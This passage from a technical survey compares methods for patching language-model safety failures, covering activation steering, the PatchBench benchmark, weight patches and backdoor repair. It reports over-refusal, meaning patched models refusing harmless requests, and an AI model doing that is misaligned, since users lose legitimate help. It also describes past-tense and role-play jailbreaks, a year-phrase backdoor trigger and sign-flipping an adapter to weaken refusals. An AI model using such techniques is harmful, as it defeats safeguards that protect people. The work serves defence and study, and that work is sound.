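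On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The harmless prompts were easy, though, because they came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that also supplied the harmless training examples, and few of them resemble the nurse's question. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) also reports that CAST's standard implementation checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, so an answer that turns harmful later can't trigger it.

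AdaSteer replaces the on/off switch with a variable strength. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, measure each prompt's position along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. The harmfulness direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmless ones that it answers. The steering formula has two parts:

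*h*′ = *h* + λ₁*v*₁ + λ₂*v*₂

The vector *v*₁ pushes toward refusal and *v*₂ toward compliance. Each λ is a linear function of the prompt's position along one direction, fitted to examples where the researchers knew how much steering was needed. *v*₂ is constructed to lie on the same line as *v*₁, so the second push partly cancels the first.

On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance strength averaged 0.22 to 0.32 for harmless prompts and at most 0.10 for any of seven kinds of jailbreak. Most of the protection for harmless requests comes from this second push. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 97.8% to 74.4%, while the defence against jailbreaks hardly changed.

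AlphaSteer computes a new steering vector for every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, multiply the activation by a matrix Δ and add the result:

*h*′ = *h* + λΔ*h*

Ideally, Δ*h* is zero for harmless prompts and equal to *r* for harmful ones. To approximate this, the researchers collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. A matrix *P* keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. The researchers set Δ = *MP* and fit *M* by least squares so that *MPh* is close to *r* for the harmful training prompts.

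In the example, harmless activations vary only in their first number, so *P* erases that number and keeps the second. The steering vector is the second number times *r*. Steering adds nothing to the ordinary prompt's activation and all of *r* to the jailbreak's. It adds 0.6*r* to the activation of the nurse's question, moving it to (3.8, 1.2), just short of a refusal. If that activation had started at (2, 0.8), its first number would have risen to 4.4 and the model would have refused. The protection therefore covers prompts like those in the harmless training set, and weakens as a prompt's activation moves away from theirs.

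Sheng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the refusal vector on every prompt stopped every jailbreak but cut compliance with the safe prompts from 92.4% to 4.0%. AlphaSteer stopped 91.9% of jailbreaks and kept compliance at 91.2%.

These comparisons are hard to trust, because results for rival methods vary so much from paper to paper and each new method outperformed its rivals in its own developers' tests. With CAST, Gemma-2-9B resisted AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, 91% of the time according to Sheng and colleagues and 8% according to Zhao and colleagues, although the two papers share three authors and the unsteered model did badly in both. Sheng and colleagues also found that all three of their models got every maths problem wrong with CAST, probably because its condition misclassified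 maths as harmful. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), AlphaSteer does worse than a newer method, especially on Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaSteer's developers had found little loss.

### A fix for one known jailbreak

Some models refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but will explain how people made them in the past. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, designed a fix specifically for this weakness. They compared requests for which the past tense worked as a jailbreak with requests for which it failed, and looked for attention heads involved only in the successes. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. Switching off the heads they found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 29%, which suggests that these heads are only part of the cause.

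Park and colleagues then trained a set of multipliers that strengthen or weaken individual channels in those heads. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. The finished patch is therefore a change to the weights, although it began as a change to activations.

Park and colleagues' method reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 8% and left its MMLU score at 68.2%. But refusals of difficult harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%, and on Qwen2.5-7B they rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. Park and colleagues say the method minimises over-refusal, which is true only in comparison with some harsher alternatives. For example, training on one mix of ordinary fine-tuning data made Llama refuse 80.3% of the same prompts.

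The past-tense patch also made Llama more resistant to two other attacks, whose success rates fell from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. Together with the over-refusal, this suggests that the patch made the model more inclined to refuse in general, even though the fault had been located in a few attention heads.

### How PatchBench tests a repair

The harmless prompts in all these tests came from general collections unrelated to the failures a patch was meant to fix. In October 2026, Canesse and colleagues published PatchBench, which tests a patch on prompts close to each failure.

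The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and removed duplicates, malformed entries and prompts with only weak harmful intent, which left 15,314. They gave each prompt to eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, producing 122,512 answers. The WildGuard classifier classified 6,380 of these as unsafe answers that complied with the request.

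A language model then compared pairs of these answers and judged which was more harmful. The researchers used these judgments to rank each model's answers with the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. They read the top 200 answers for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 confirmed failures in total. About 39% concern weapons, 36% computer attacks, and the rest other crimes, fraud and abuse. Starting from confirmed failures matters because a patch has nothing to repair if the model already refuses the prompt.

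For each failure, another model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

| Type of neighbour | Number | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the harmful prompt | 10 | Refusal |
| Translations into French and Spanish | 2 | Refusal |
| Changes in punctuation | 3 | Refusal |
| Upper and lower case swapped | 1 | Refusal |
| Spelling or grammar mistakes | 3 | Refusal |
| Harmless prompts with the same structure | 5 | Answer |
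| Harmless prompts with the same key words | 5 | Answer |

The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, counting the original and its 19 variants, that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse. If a patched model refuses 18 of the 20 harmful prompts and 3 of the 10 harmless ones, it scores 90 for correction and 70 for preservation. Each score is then averaged over the model's 50 failures.

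### Results on four models

Canesse and colleagues tested the four steering methods on one model from each family: Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Correction | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| | Preservation | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 94.2 |
| | MMLU | 66.5 | 45.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
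| Mistral 7B | Correction | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| | Preservation | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| | MMLU | 62.0 | 40.4 | 60.8 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 8B | Correction | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 87.7 |
| | Preservation | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| | MMLU | 68.3 | 62.1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 4B | Correction | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 87.6 | 65.8 |
| | Preservation | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
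| | MMLU | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

AST corrects most failures but is a poor repair. On Gemma, it raised correction from 18.2 to 87.1 but lowered preservation from 98.8 to 28.4, so the model refused about seven in ten nearby harmless requests. AdaSteer achieved the same correction on Gemma and kept preservation at 86.7, so a method can make the model refuse most harmful prompts without making it refuse nearly as many harmless ones.

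The best result was AlphaSteer's on Qwen, with 92.5 for correction and 94.2 for preservation, but the method did not do as well on the other models. Gemma with AlphaSteer failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts, and on Llama, every method lowered preservation by at least 23 points. These losses occurred even though Canesse and colleagues had tuned the methods on separate prompts that included both types of harmless neighbour. A vendor that tuned a patch only on general prompts might do worse.

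The exact scores also depend on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation score fell by another 10 points on both Llama and Gemma. Canesse and colleagues call the differences marginal, which understates a 10-point drop, but the four methods kept the same ranking by average score.

### Why a general knowledge test misses the damage

On Llama, CAST lost 26.3 points of preservation but only 0.07 points on MMLU, a net loss of about ten questions out of 14,000. This is partly because CAST leaves the model unchanged when its condition doesn't fire, and exam questions about algebra or law seldom look like requests for weapons. AST steers every question, so its damage shows up in MMLU scores.

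The test's format may also hide refusals. Testers usually compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model cannot decline. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence, from questions about dangerous knowledge, that models are less likely to refuse when they must answer with a letter. The nearly unchanged MMLU scores of the Llama models with policy patches are therefore weak evidence that those patches are harmless.

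MMLU still reveals problems that the preservation score misses. On Gemma, AlphaSteer preserved 94.8% of harmless neighbours but lowered the model's MMLU score by 10.2 points, and the pattern on Mistral was similar. The preservation score counts any answer that isn't a refusal as preserved, even if it is wrong or garbled. A vendor choosing a method for Gemma would pick CAST based on MMLU alone, but AlphaSteer based on preservation alone.

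### Blocking by word and by form

The two types of harmless neighbour distinguish two kinds of over-refusal. Lexical over-blocking is refusing a harmless prompt because it contains words from the harmful one, and structural over-blocking is refusing it because it has the same form. For example, one of the confirmed failures is a request for five ways to silence a pistol with common tools and everyday materials. A lexical neighbour might be a question about why pistols are so loud, and a structural neighbour might be a request for five ways to quiet a squeaky door with the same tools and materials.

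Researchers have known about the lexical kind for longer. The XSTest paper attributes it to "lexical overfitting", which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. The structural kind is less intuitive, since a question about a squeaky door contains nothing alarming. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained to refuse harmful prompts also learn to react to the harmless wording in those prompts. In the models' activations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the ones they answered.

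Grammar alone may affect whether a prompt is refused. In an experiment in *Mood Matters* (2026), harmless prompts were refused 25% of the time when phrased as commands and 30% when phrased as statements, more often than in any other form. These two forms also had the highest refusal rates for harmful requests.

To build the condition vector for CAST, a steering method, Canesse and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The two groups differ in intent, but probably also in length, layout and phrasing, and the vector can reflect any of these differences instead of intent. Using harmless training prompts that closely match the harmful ones in form might reduce this problem.

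The type of over-blocking varies with the method and the model. CAST's losses were more structural on Llama and more lexical on Gemma. AlphaSteer's losses on Llama were almost entirely structural, which may explain why it did well on XSTest, where the difficulty is mainly lexical. The same explanation doesn't fit AdaSteer, which slightly increased Llama's compliance with harmless prompts in tests by Zhao and colleagues, from 94.4% to 97.9%, but caused substantial lexical losses on the same model in PatchBench. Canesse and colleagues trained their own version of AdaSteer on different prompts, so either the training data or the harder test could explain the difference.

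### Larger models and other patches

The main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Canesse and colleagues also tested Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. There was still a trade-off, but the methods ranked differently. AlphaSteer had the highest correction score, 79.7, and the lowest preservation score, 74.8. AST preserved 94.5% of harmless neighbours, practically the same as CAST, and corrected more failures (62.5% compared with 44.6%), so CAST's condition brought no visible benefit on this model.

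Such reversals may arise partly because each method is reported at only one strength per model. Weaker steering would normally lower correction and raise preservation, so AST's good preservation on Scout might just reflect a weaker setting. Scores at several strengths would show whether one method is more selective than another.

PatchBench scores have so far been published only for steering, although the same prompts would work for policy patches and LoRA adapters. The benchmark tests prompts close to one failure at a time, but each method used a single patch per model for all 50 failures. A patch made for one failure might affect fewer harmless requests. A vendor would then need many patches, and Canesse and colleagues warn that repairs could interfere with each other and that small losses around each failure could add up.

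## Weight changes that restore lost safety or repair one failure

A weight patch changes the model itself, so every copy of the patched weights includes the fix, whereas steering has to be applied each time the model runs. Researchers use weight patches to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning and to repair a failure that a user has reported. Restoring lost safety is easier in one respect, because the original aligned model still exists and vendors can use its behaviour as a reference for the repair, while a report of one bad answer gives them much less guidance.

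### How much safety fine-tuning removes

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dialogue summaries, database queries and school maths. The attack success rate rose every time. Summaries raised it most, from 1.5% to 30.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.6% to 45.2% on Mistral-7B and from 12.1% to 33.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest increases came from maths, which left Llama at 7.6%. Mixing 100 harmful examples into the same datasets pushed the rate above 93% in every case. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on database queries through the company's paid service raised its rate from 0% to 12.4%.

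Models published by other people show no such clear pattern. The four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B that Han and Takahashi tested were no less safe on average than the original, but they refused harmless requests far more often. A derivative of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker tried to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original. A vendor therefore can't assume a derivative needs to refuse more. For the Qwen models, a patch that only strengthens refusal would worsen their main fault, which is refusing harmless requests.

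### Adding back the difference

RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria published in 2024, treats safety as the difference between two sets of weights. The vendor fine-tunes a copy of the aligned model to be unsafe, subtracts its weights from the aligned model's, and adds part of the difference to a derivative:

δ = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unsafe copy)

*W*(repaired) = *W*(derivative) + γδ

If a weight is 0.80 in the aligned model and 0.60 in the unsafe copy, its δ is 0.20. With a strength γ of 0.5, the repair adds 0.10 to that weight in every derivative. This can work if harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in roughly the same direction no matter who does it. δ has one number for each weight it changes, so it can be as large as the model.

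A weight change applied at one strength rarely suits every customer's fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues applied RESTA to two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on harmful answers and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. As they increased the strength, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

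SafetyLock steers a model's activations without changing its weights. It computes the steering directions once, from the aligned model, and reuses them on every derivative. According to Han and Takahashi, its developers reported that harmful answers fell from about 60% to less than 1% on models trained on toxic data. Reuse depends on the derivative still representing refusal in much the same way as the original. Han and Takahashi found that the similarity between refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among relatives of Llama-3.2-1B, where 1 means identical, so the assumption is safe for only some derivatives.

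### Retraining on a single example

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Zhang and colleagues repair a fine-tuned model by training it for ten passes on a single example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" paired with a refusal. They searched 256 candidates for the example that would bring the model's answers to harmful prompts closest to the aligned model's, while keeping its answers on the customer's task close to the fine-tuned model's.

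After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 95.5%. Training it on the single refusal reduced the rate to 0%. The same repair reduced the rate from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen, slightly below each model's rate before the harmful training. Task scores changed by at most 0.3 points, and the repair took one or two minutes of GPU time. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully, though with at least ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts.

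Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the gradient, the list of changes to each weight that would make the refusal more likely. In the four open models, the 20 strongest directions account for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. These directions also overlap heavily with those computed from all 256 refusals. Different refusals therefore push the weights in almost the same direction, so a single refusal can replace many.

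The choice of refusal still matters. On Llama-2-7B, three general refusals left an attack success rate of 0% to 0.3%, while a refusal to write malware left 16.4% and a refusal to give financial advice left 15.2%. Using more examples reduced task scores and added little safety. In a related experiment, adding the main safety directions directly to the weights caused the model to start rejecting ordinary requests once the strength exceeded about 1.2.

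Zhang and colleagues say that recovery doesn't depend on how much harmful data the model has seen, and in their own tests it worked after 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues got very different results with the same method:

| Harmful training data | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Qwen3.5-9B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples (ShadowAlignment) | 100% | 36% |
| 500 examples (PureBad) | 67% | 53% |
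| 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) | 13% | 2% |

The two groups used different harmful data, test questions and judges, and Li and colleagues were comparing the method with their own competing one. Any of these could explain part of the gap. But a repair that leaves only 2% of answers safe has clearly failed, so one example is not always enough to restore safety.

### Training a patch on simulated damage

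The competing method is TRACE. Instead of repairing each customer's model separately, the vendor simulates harmful fine-tuning in advance and trains one patch that works throughout. Training alternates between two updates. One damages the model θ a little further, using harmful examples and ordinary ones. The other leaves θ alone and improves the patch φ, a LoRA adapter, using refusals and ordinary examples:

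θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇*L*(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, ordinary tasks)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′ ∇*L*(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, ordinary tasks)

*L* is the same imitation loss that policy patches use, and η and η′ set the size of each step. Training optimizes the patch to restore refusals in models with many levels of damage, from slight to severe. The vendor then adds the same φ to every customer's model, which takes about half a second per model.

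Li and colleagues simulated the damage with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, then tested the patch on models trained on other datasets. With the patch, both models gave only safe answers after training on any of the three harmful datasets in the table above. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a real task, at least 94% of answers were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched model's. Another method, SafeDelta, which cuts back the parts of a customer's update that conflict with safety, was about as safe on the mixed data but reduced Llama's maths accuracy from 40% to 2%, while TRACE left it practically unchanged.

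Replacing RESTA's usual δ with the TRACE adapter also raised its share of safe answers from 74.4% to 97.8% and its summary score from 6.3% to 46.3%. Much of RESTA's earlier poor performance therefore came from the specific vector it added rather than from the method of adding one.

The tests don't measure over-refusal. Summaries, database queries and maths problems contain little that sounds dangerous, so a model could keep its scores on them and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about fatal doses. The patch was learned from refusals, and the main results don't show where the patched model stops answering and starts refusing.

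### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi measured both safety and over-refusal. Their Safety Direction Adapter needs no training, and one adapter works for all models derived from the same aligned model.

Han and Takahashi first find a direction in the aligned model, much as in activation steering, then scale it to length 1 and call it *v*. They tried six variants of the procedure. The one they used for their main results computes a separate *v* for each layer from about 6,000 prompts, which takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

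Next they turn *v* into a change to the weights:

Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

*W* is a table of weights whose output goes into the layer's activations, and λ is the strength, 0.2 for the smaller models. Because *v* is a single column and *v*ᵀ*W* is a single row, the result is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the adapter stores only 8,192 numbers.

The amount the patch adds depends on the request. For an input *x*, it adds λ(*v* · *Wx*) times *v* to the output, where *Wx* is what the aligned model's layer would produce for that input. Suppose λ is 0.2 and *v* is (1, 0). If the aligned layer would produce (3, 1) for a harmful request and a derivative's layer produces only (1, 1), the patch adds 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, to the first number, so the derivative produces (1.6, 1). For a harmless request where the aligned layer would produce (0, 1), the patch adds nothing.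 Plain activation steering would add the same amount in both cases.

The last step is to attach the adapter to a derivative when it loads. This doesn't require knowing how the derivative was trained, and an operator can detach the adapter later. Flipping the sign of λ produces an adapter that weakens refusals, so Han and Takahashi want adapter files released only in stages, after a review for misuse.

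### What the 15-benchmark audit found

The audit covers 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark to find directions and scored the models on the rest. The results therefore apply to new prompts of familiar kinds. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Models | Version | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
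|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Aligned original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| | Eight derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| | Derivatives with patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Aligned original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| | Four derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| | Derivatives with patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

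Han and Takahashi report that the patch recovered about 55% of the overall gap on Llama and 36% on Qwen. These percentages compare averages and overstate the repair. On Llama, the largest loss was in general ability, and the patch restored none of it. The average rose mainly because safety ended up 3.5 points above its original level. On Qwen, the derivatives' main fault was refusing harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse while raising two scores that had hardly fallen. If gains beyond the original level don't count, the patch restored about 8 of the 19 points lost across the four scores on Llama, and 3 of 32 on Qwen.

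The side effects grew with model size. On four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, safety rose by 1.3 points and acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.4. On four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, so the patch slightly lowered the average score.

Han and Takahashi also ran RESTA and SafetyLock on the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, each at one fixed strength. The figures are changes from the unpatched derivatives:

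| Method | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock clearly made the models accept fewer harmless requests. RESTA and the adapter tie on the average, but RESTA was the only one of the three that made the models accept more harmless requests. The adapter's advantages over RESTA are its safety score and its size. The zero for general ability means little, because the aligned original scores only 16.9 and its derivatives could not fall much lower.

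Judging errors could also produce differences of two or three points. Three language models voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 items. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, the change in safety on the small models sometimes switched from a gain to a loss. In some cases, the two versions' answers began almost identically but received different labels.

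Averages also hide individual failures. Three of the eight Llama derivatives were 1.1 to 2.0 points worse overall with the patch. Han and Takahashi improved one of them by changing only the harmless prompts used to find *v*. With their original prompts, which came from benchmarks of over-refusal and general knowledge, the patch lowered the model's acceptance of harmless requests by 4.8 points. With everyday instructions from Alpaca, it raised acceptance by 1.2 points. A Qwen derivative improved in the same way. This is surprising, because over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and these ought to give a more selective direction. Two models are too few to establish which prompts work better, but they show that a vendor should test the choice of harmless prompts as carefully as the choice of harmful ones.

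### Repairing a backdoor from one report

Every method so far starts from an aligned model or a general idea of what a refusal looks like. Patcher, a method from Gao and colleagues, instead starts from one reported prompt *x* and the harmful answer *r* it produced. Because the prompt may contain a hidden trigger, Patcher searches for one before changing any weights.

The search measures how strongly each token of the prompt affects the answer. The software computes the loss −log p(*r* | *x*), then works out how fast it would change if the embedding *e*ᵢ of each token changed slightly:

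*S*ᵢ = ‖∇ −log p(*r* | *x*)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to *e*ᵢ

Trigger tokens should have much higher scores than ordinary words, because the attacker trained the model to react to them. Clustering splits the scores into a high group and a low group and treats the high group as the trigger, so no one has to guess how long the trigger is. On Llama-3.1-8B, this found 90% to 98% of the trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger. But the clustering always produces two groups, so it will pick out a "trigger" even in a prompt that has none.

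The repair uses 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts that the attacker never touched. The software inserts the suspected trigger into the harmful prompts at random positions, keeping its tokens in their original order, and trains the model to refuse these prompts with and without the trigger. Two more loss terms penalise the patched model for drifting from the unpatched one, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. The unpatched model is a useful reference for those harmful prompts because, despite its backdoor, it behaves well when the trigger is absent. Without that term, heavy training on one stock refusal could erode the model's resistance to ordinary jailbreaks.

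Gao and colleagues tested five ways of planting a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, each combined with four ordinary tasks. The repair cut the success rate of triggered harmful requests from 91%–99% to 0%–5%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by at most 5 points. Results were similar on two other models, each with 7 billion parameters. However, the triggers varied little, since four of the five attacks used the phrase "Current year: 2026" and the fifth added two nonsense words to it.

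General safety repairs worked poorly against the same backdoors. Attacks still succeeded 78% to 99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and 43% to 98% of the time after retraining on one safe example. Zhang and colleagues had reported complete recovery from a backdoor on the same model, but they had planted it with about 100 triggered examples, compared with 5,000 here. Gao and colleagues also tried "safety policy patching", which appears to be the learned prefix of Arif and colleagues. In 17 of 20 cases, at least 90% of attacks still succeeded. Training a patch without the trigger is unlikely to remove the trigger's effect.

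### Finding the token where the fault begins

FORGE, by Hsu and colleagues, repairs toxic and biased text one token at a time. The model first writes its answer, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the text after each new token. When the score first passes 0.1, the software tries removing each of the last five tokens in turn, then makes the repair at the position of the token whose removal lowers the score most.

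An edit also needs a target, but a toxic sentence has no single correct replacement. FORGE therefore tries each of the 30 most likely tokens at that position and checks whether the resulting text is still toxic. The edit then suppresses the tokens that keep the text toxic and favors the most likely of the rest. For example, if the model gives a toxic word a score of 5.0 and the best acceptable word 4.6, the edit must shift the difference by at least 0.5, because the acceptable word has to end up at least 0.1 ahead.

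One version of FORGE makes this change in the last table of weights, which turns activations into token scores. If *h* is the activation at the repaired position, the requirement is

(*W*(preferred) − *W*(toxic)) · *h* ≥ 0.1

where each *W* is the row of weights for that token. A solver looks for the smallest change that satisfies this inequality together with many others, which keep the top-ranked token the same on 50 neutral prompts and at positions repaired earlier. The other version edits layers in the middle of the model and restricts the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

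After each edit, the model writes the whole answer again, and FORGE undoes the edit if the answer's toxicity has risen by more than 0.02. Without this check, an edit could remove one toxic word but cause another later in the answer. On GPT-2, 9 of 42 training prompts needed repair, and FORGE rejected only 1 of 17 trial edits.

Hsu and colleagues used FORGE to repair five models of up to 3 billion parameters, with a few dozen prompts each, and tested them on 1,886 other prompts. Toxicity fell by 70.5% to 93.7%. Bias, measured as the difference in toxicity between texts about different gender groups, fell by 70.4% to 99.5%. Perplexity rose by 0.1% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same prompts also reduced bias, but it ruined the models' language, raising perplexity by at least 407%. The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because training continued until bias stopped improving.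 When they stopped it early on GPT-2, fine-tuning reduced bias by 82.6% and raised perplexity by 22.9%. FORGE's middle-layer version still did better on both measures, reducing bias by 94.1% and raising perplexity by 3.1%.

Where the edit goes matters as much as its size. The middle-layer version reduced bias more on GPT-2 and the Llama models, while the last-table version reduced it more on the Qwen models. When the researchers switched off layers one at a time, they found that the layer that most affected toxicity was two thirds of the way up in Llama-3.2-1B but close to the output in Qwen2.5-3B.

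At each training step, *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) finds the block of layers with the largest gradient on toxic examples and updates only that block, so the location can change during training. On three models of 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, this reduced toxicity 43.6% more than DPO did, with 46% less damage to fluency. Layer-AdvPatcher, a 2025 defence against jailbreaks, finds the layers that tend to start an answer to a harmful request with words of agreement, and trains that tendency out of them.

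### Which examples to repair with

Li and Wang studied the choice of examples for removing toxicity from four models of 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. They combined several repair methods, including DPO and IRepair, with five ways of picking a subset of the training data:

- at random
- spread as widely as possible over different meanings
- the examples with the largest gradients
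- a mix from every level of difficulty
- unusual examples, found by grouping the data by meaning and taking those farthest from the centre of each group

Selecting unusual examples, the method Li and Wang proposed, gave the best balance of low toxicity, fluency and efficiency, and matched or beat the alternatives with much less data. Random selection remained effective for large or robust models. Selecting by gradient or difficulty took more computing and brought little benefit. The best amount of data varied with the model and the repair method, so vendors can't simply adopt a single figure.

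The advice and Zhang and colleagues' finding that the most general refusal works best apply to different faults, so they only seem to conflict. A model that has lost its refusals has to relearn only one behavior, which a typical example can teach. Toxic text comes in many forms, and typical examples would miss the rare ones.

### Access, data and reversibility

| Method | Access needed | Data needed | How to undo it | Measured side effects |
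|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Weights | Harmful examples for the unsafe copy | Subtract the vector | Slight on 1B models; severe at high strength on an 8B model |
| SafetyLock | Activations while the model runs | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Switch it off | Acceptance of harmless requests down 13.8 points |
| Safety at One Shot | Weights or a fine-tuning service | One refusal, or ten for GPT-4.1 | Restore a saved copy | Task scores down by at most 0.3 points |
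| TRACE | Weights | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, plus refusals | Detach the adapter | Task scores within 1.7 points |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Weights | About 6,000 prompts | Detach the adapter | Acceptance of harmless requests down 1.9 to 7.6 points |
| Patcher | Weights | One failure and 300 clean examples | Detach the adapter | Task accuracy down by up to 5 points |
| FORGE | Weights | A few dozen failures and 50 neutral prompts | Restore a saved copy | Perplexity up 0.1% to 20.4% |

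The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each group measured something different. Only the audit by Han and Takahashi includes over-refusal in its main results, which is part of why the figures for SafetyLock and the Safety Direction Adapter look worse. The small losses reported for TRACE and Safety at One Shot were measured on tasks that would seldom reveal over-refusal.

Anyone who only rents a model lacks the access that most of these methods require. A customer of a hosted service could retrain on a few refusals if the vendor offers fine-tuning, but could not compute gradients for a suspicious prompt or attach an adapter. The vendor's choice depends mainly on how many models need the fix. TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter require work once per aligned model and then almost none for each model derived from it, while Patcher and FORGE require starting again for each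 failure.

### What a check on the repaired case guarantees

FORGE's proofs are narrow in scope. One establishes that no single edit can raise the rewritten answer's toxicity by more than 0.02, which still allows a rise of 0.3 over the maximum of 15 edits. In the experiment, all nine GPT-2 repairs ended with no part of the answer above the toxicity threshold, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

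The other proof shows that, at the repaired position, the preferred token scores at least 0.1 higher than each suppressed toxic token. That lead is enough to prevent a toxic token from being chosen there when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, as it did in these tests. But many chatbots pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a lead of 0.1 makes the preferred token only e⁰·¹, or about 1.11, times as likely as the toxic one. If those two were the only options, the model would still choose the toxic one 47.5% of the time.

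The proof also doesn't cover a reworded prompt, because rewording produces a different activation. Suppose the difference between the two rows of weights is (0.1, −0.5). With the original activation (1, 0), the preferred token leads by 0.1. Rewording the prompt might change the activation to (0.9, 0.3), and then the toxic token leads by 0.06. Hsu and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the samples used in the repair.

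Patcher's guarantee is similarly limited, because it covers only the prompts used in training. Gao and colleagues prove that if the average refusal loss after training is ε, the model gives the standard refusal to the harmful training prompts with an average probability of at least e^(−ε). A loss of 0.05 therefore means at least 95%. But if Patcher's search for the trigger missed a necessary part, those prompts never activated the backdoor. The model could then refuse all of them and still comply when an attacker uses the full trigger.

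A vendor has to rely on sampling to test a patched model outside the repaired cases. PatchBench has 20 harmful prompts for each failure. If a patched model refused 20 independently chosen variants of a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row, and the result would hold only for variants like the ones tested.

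## Updating a separate guardrail model

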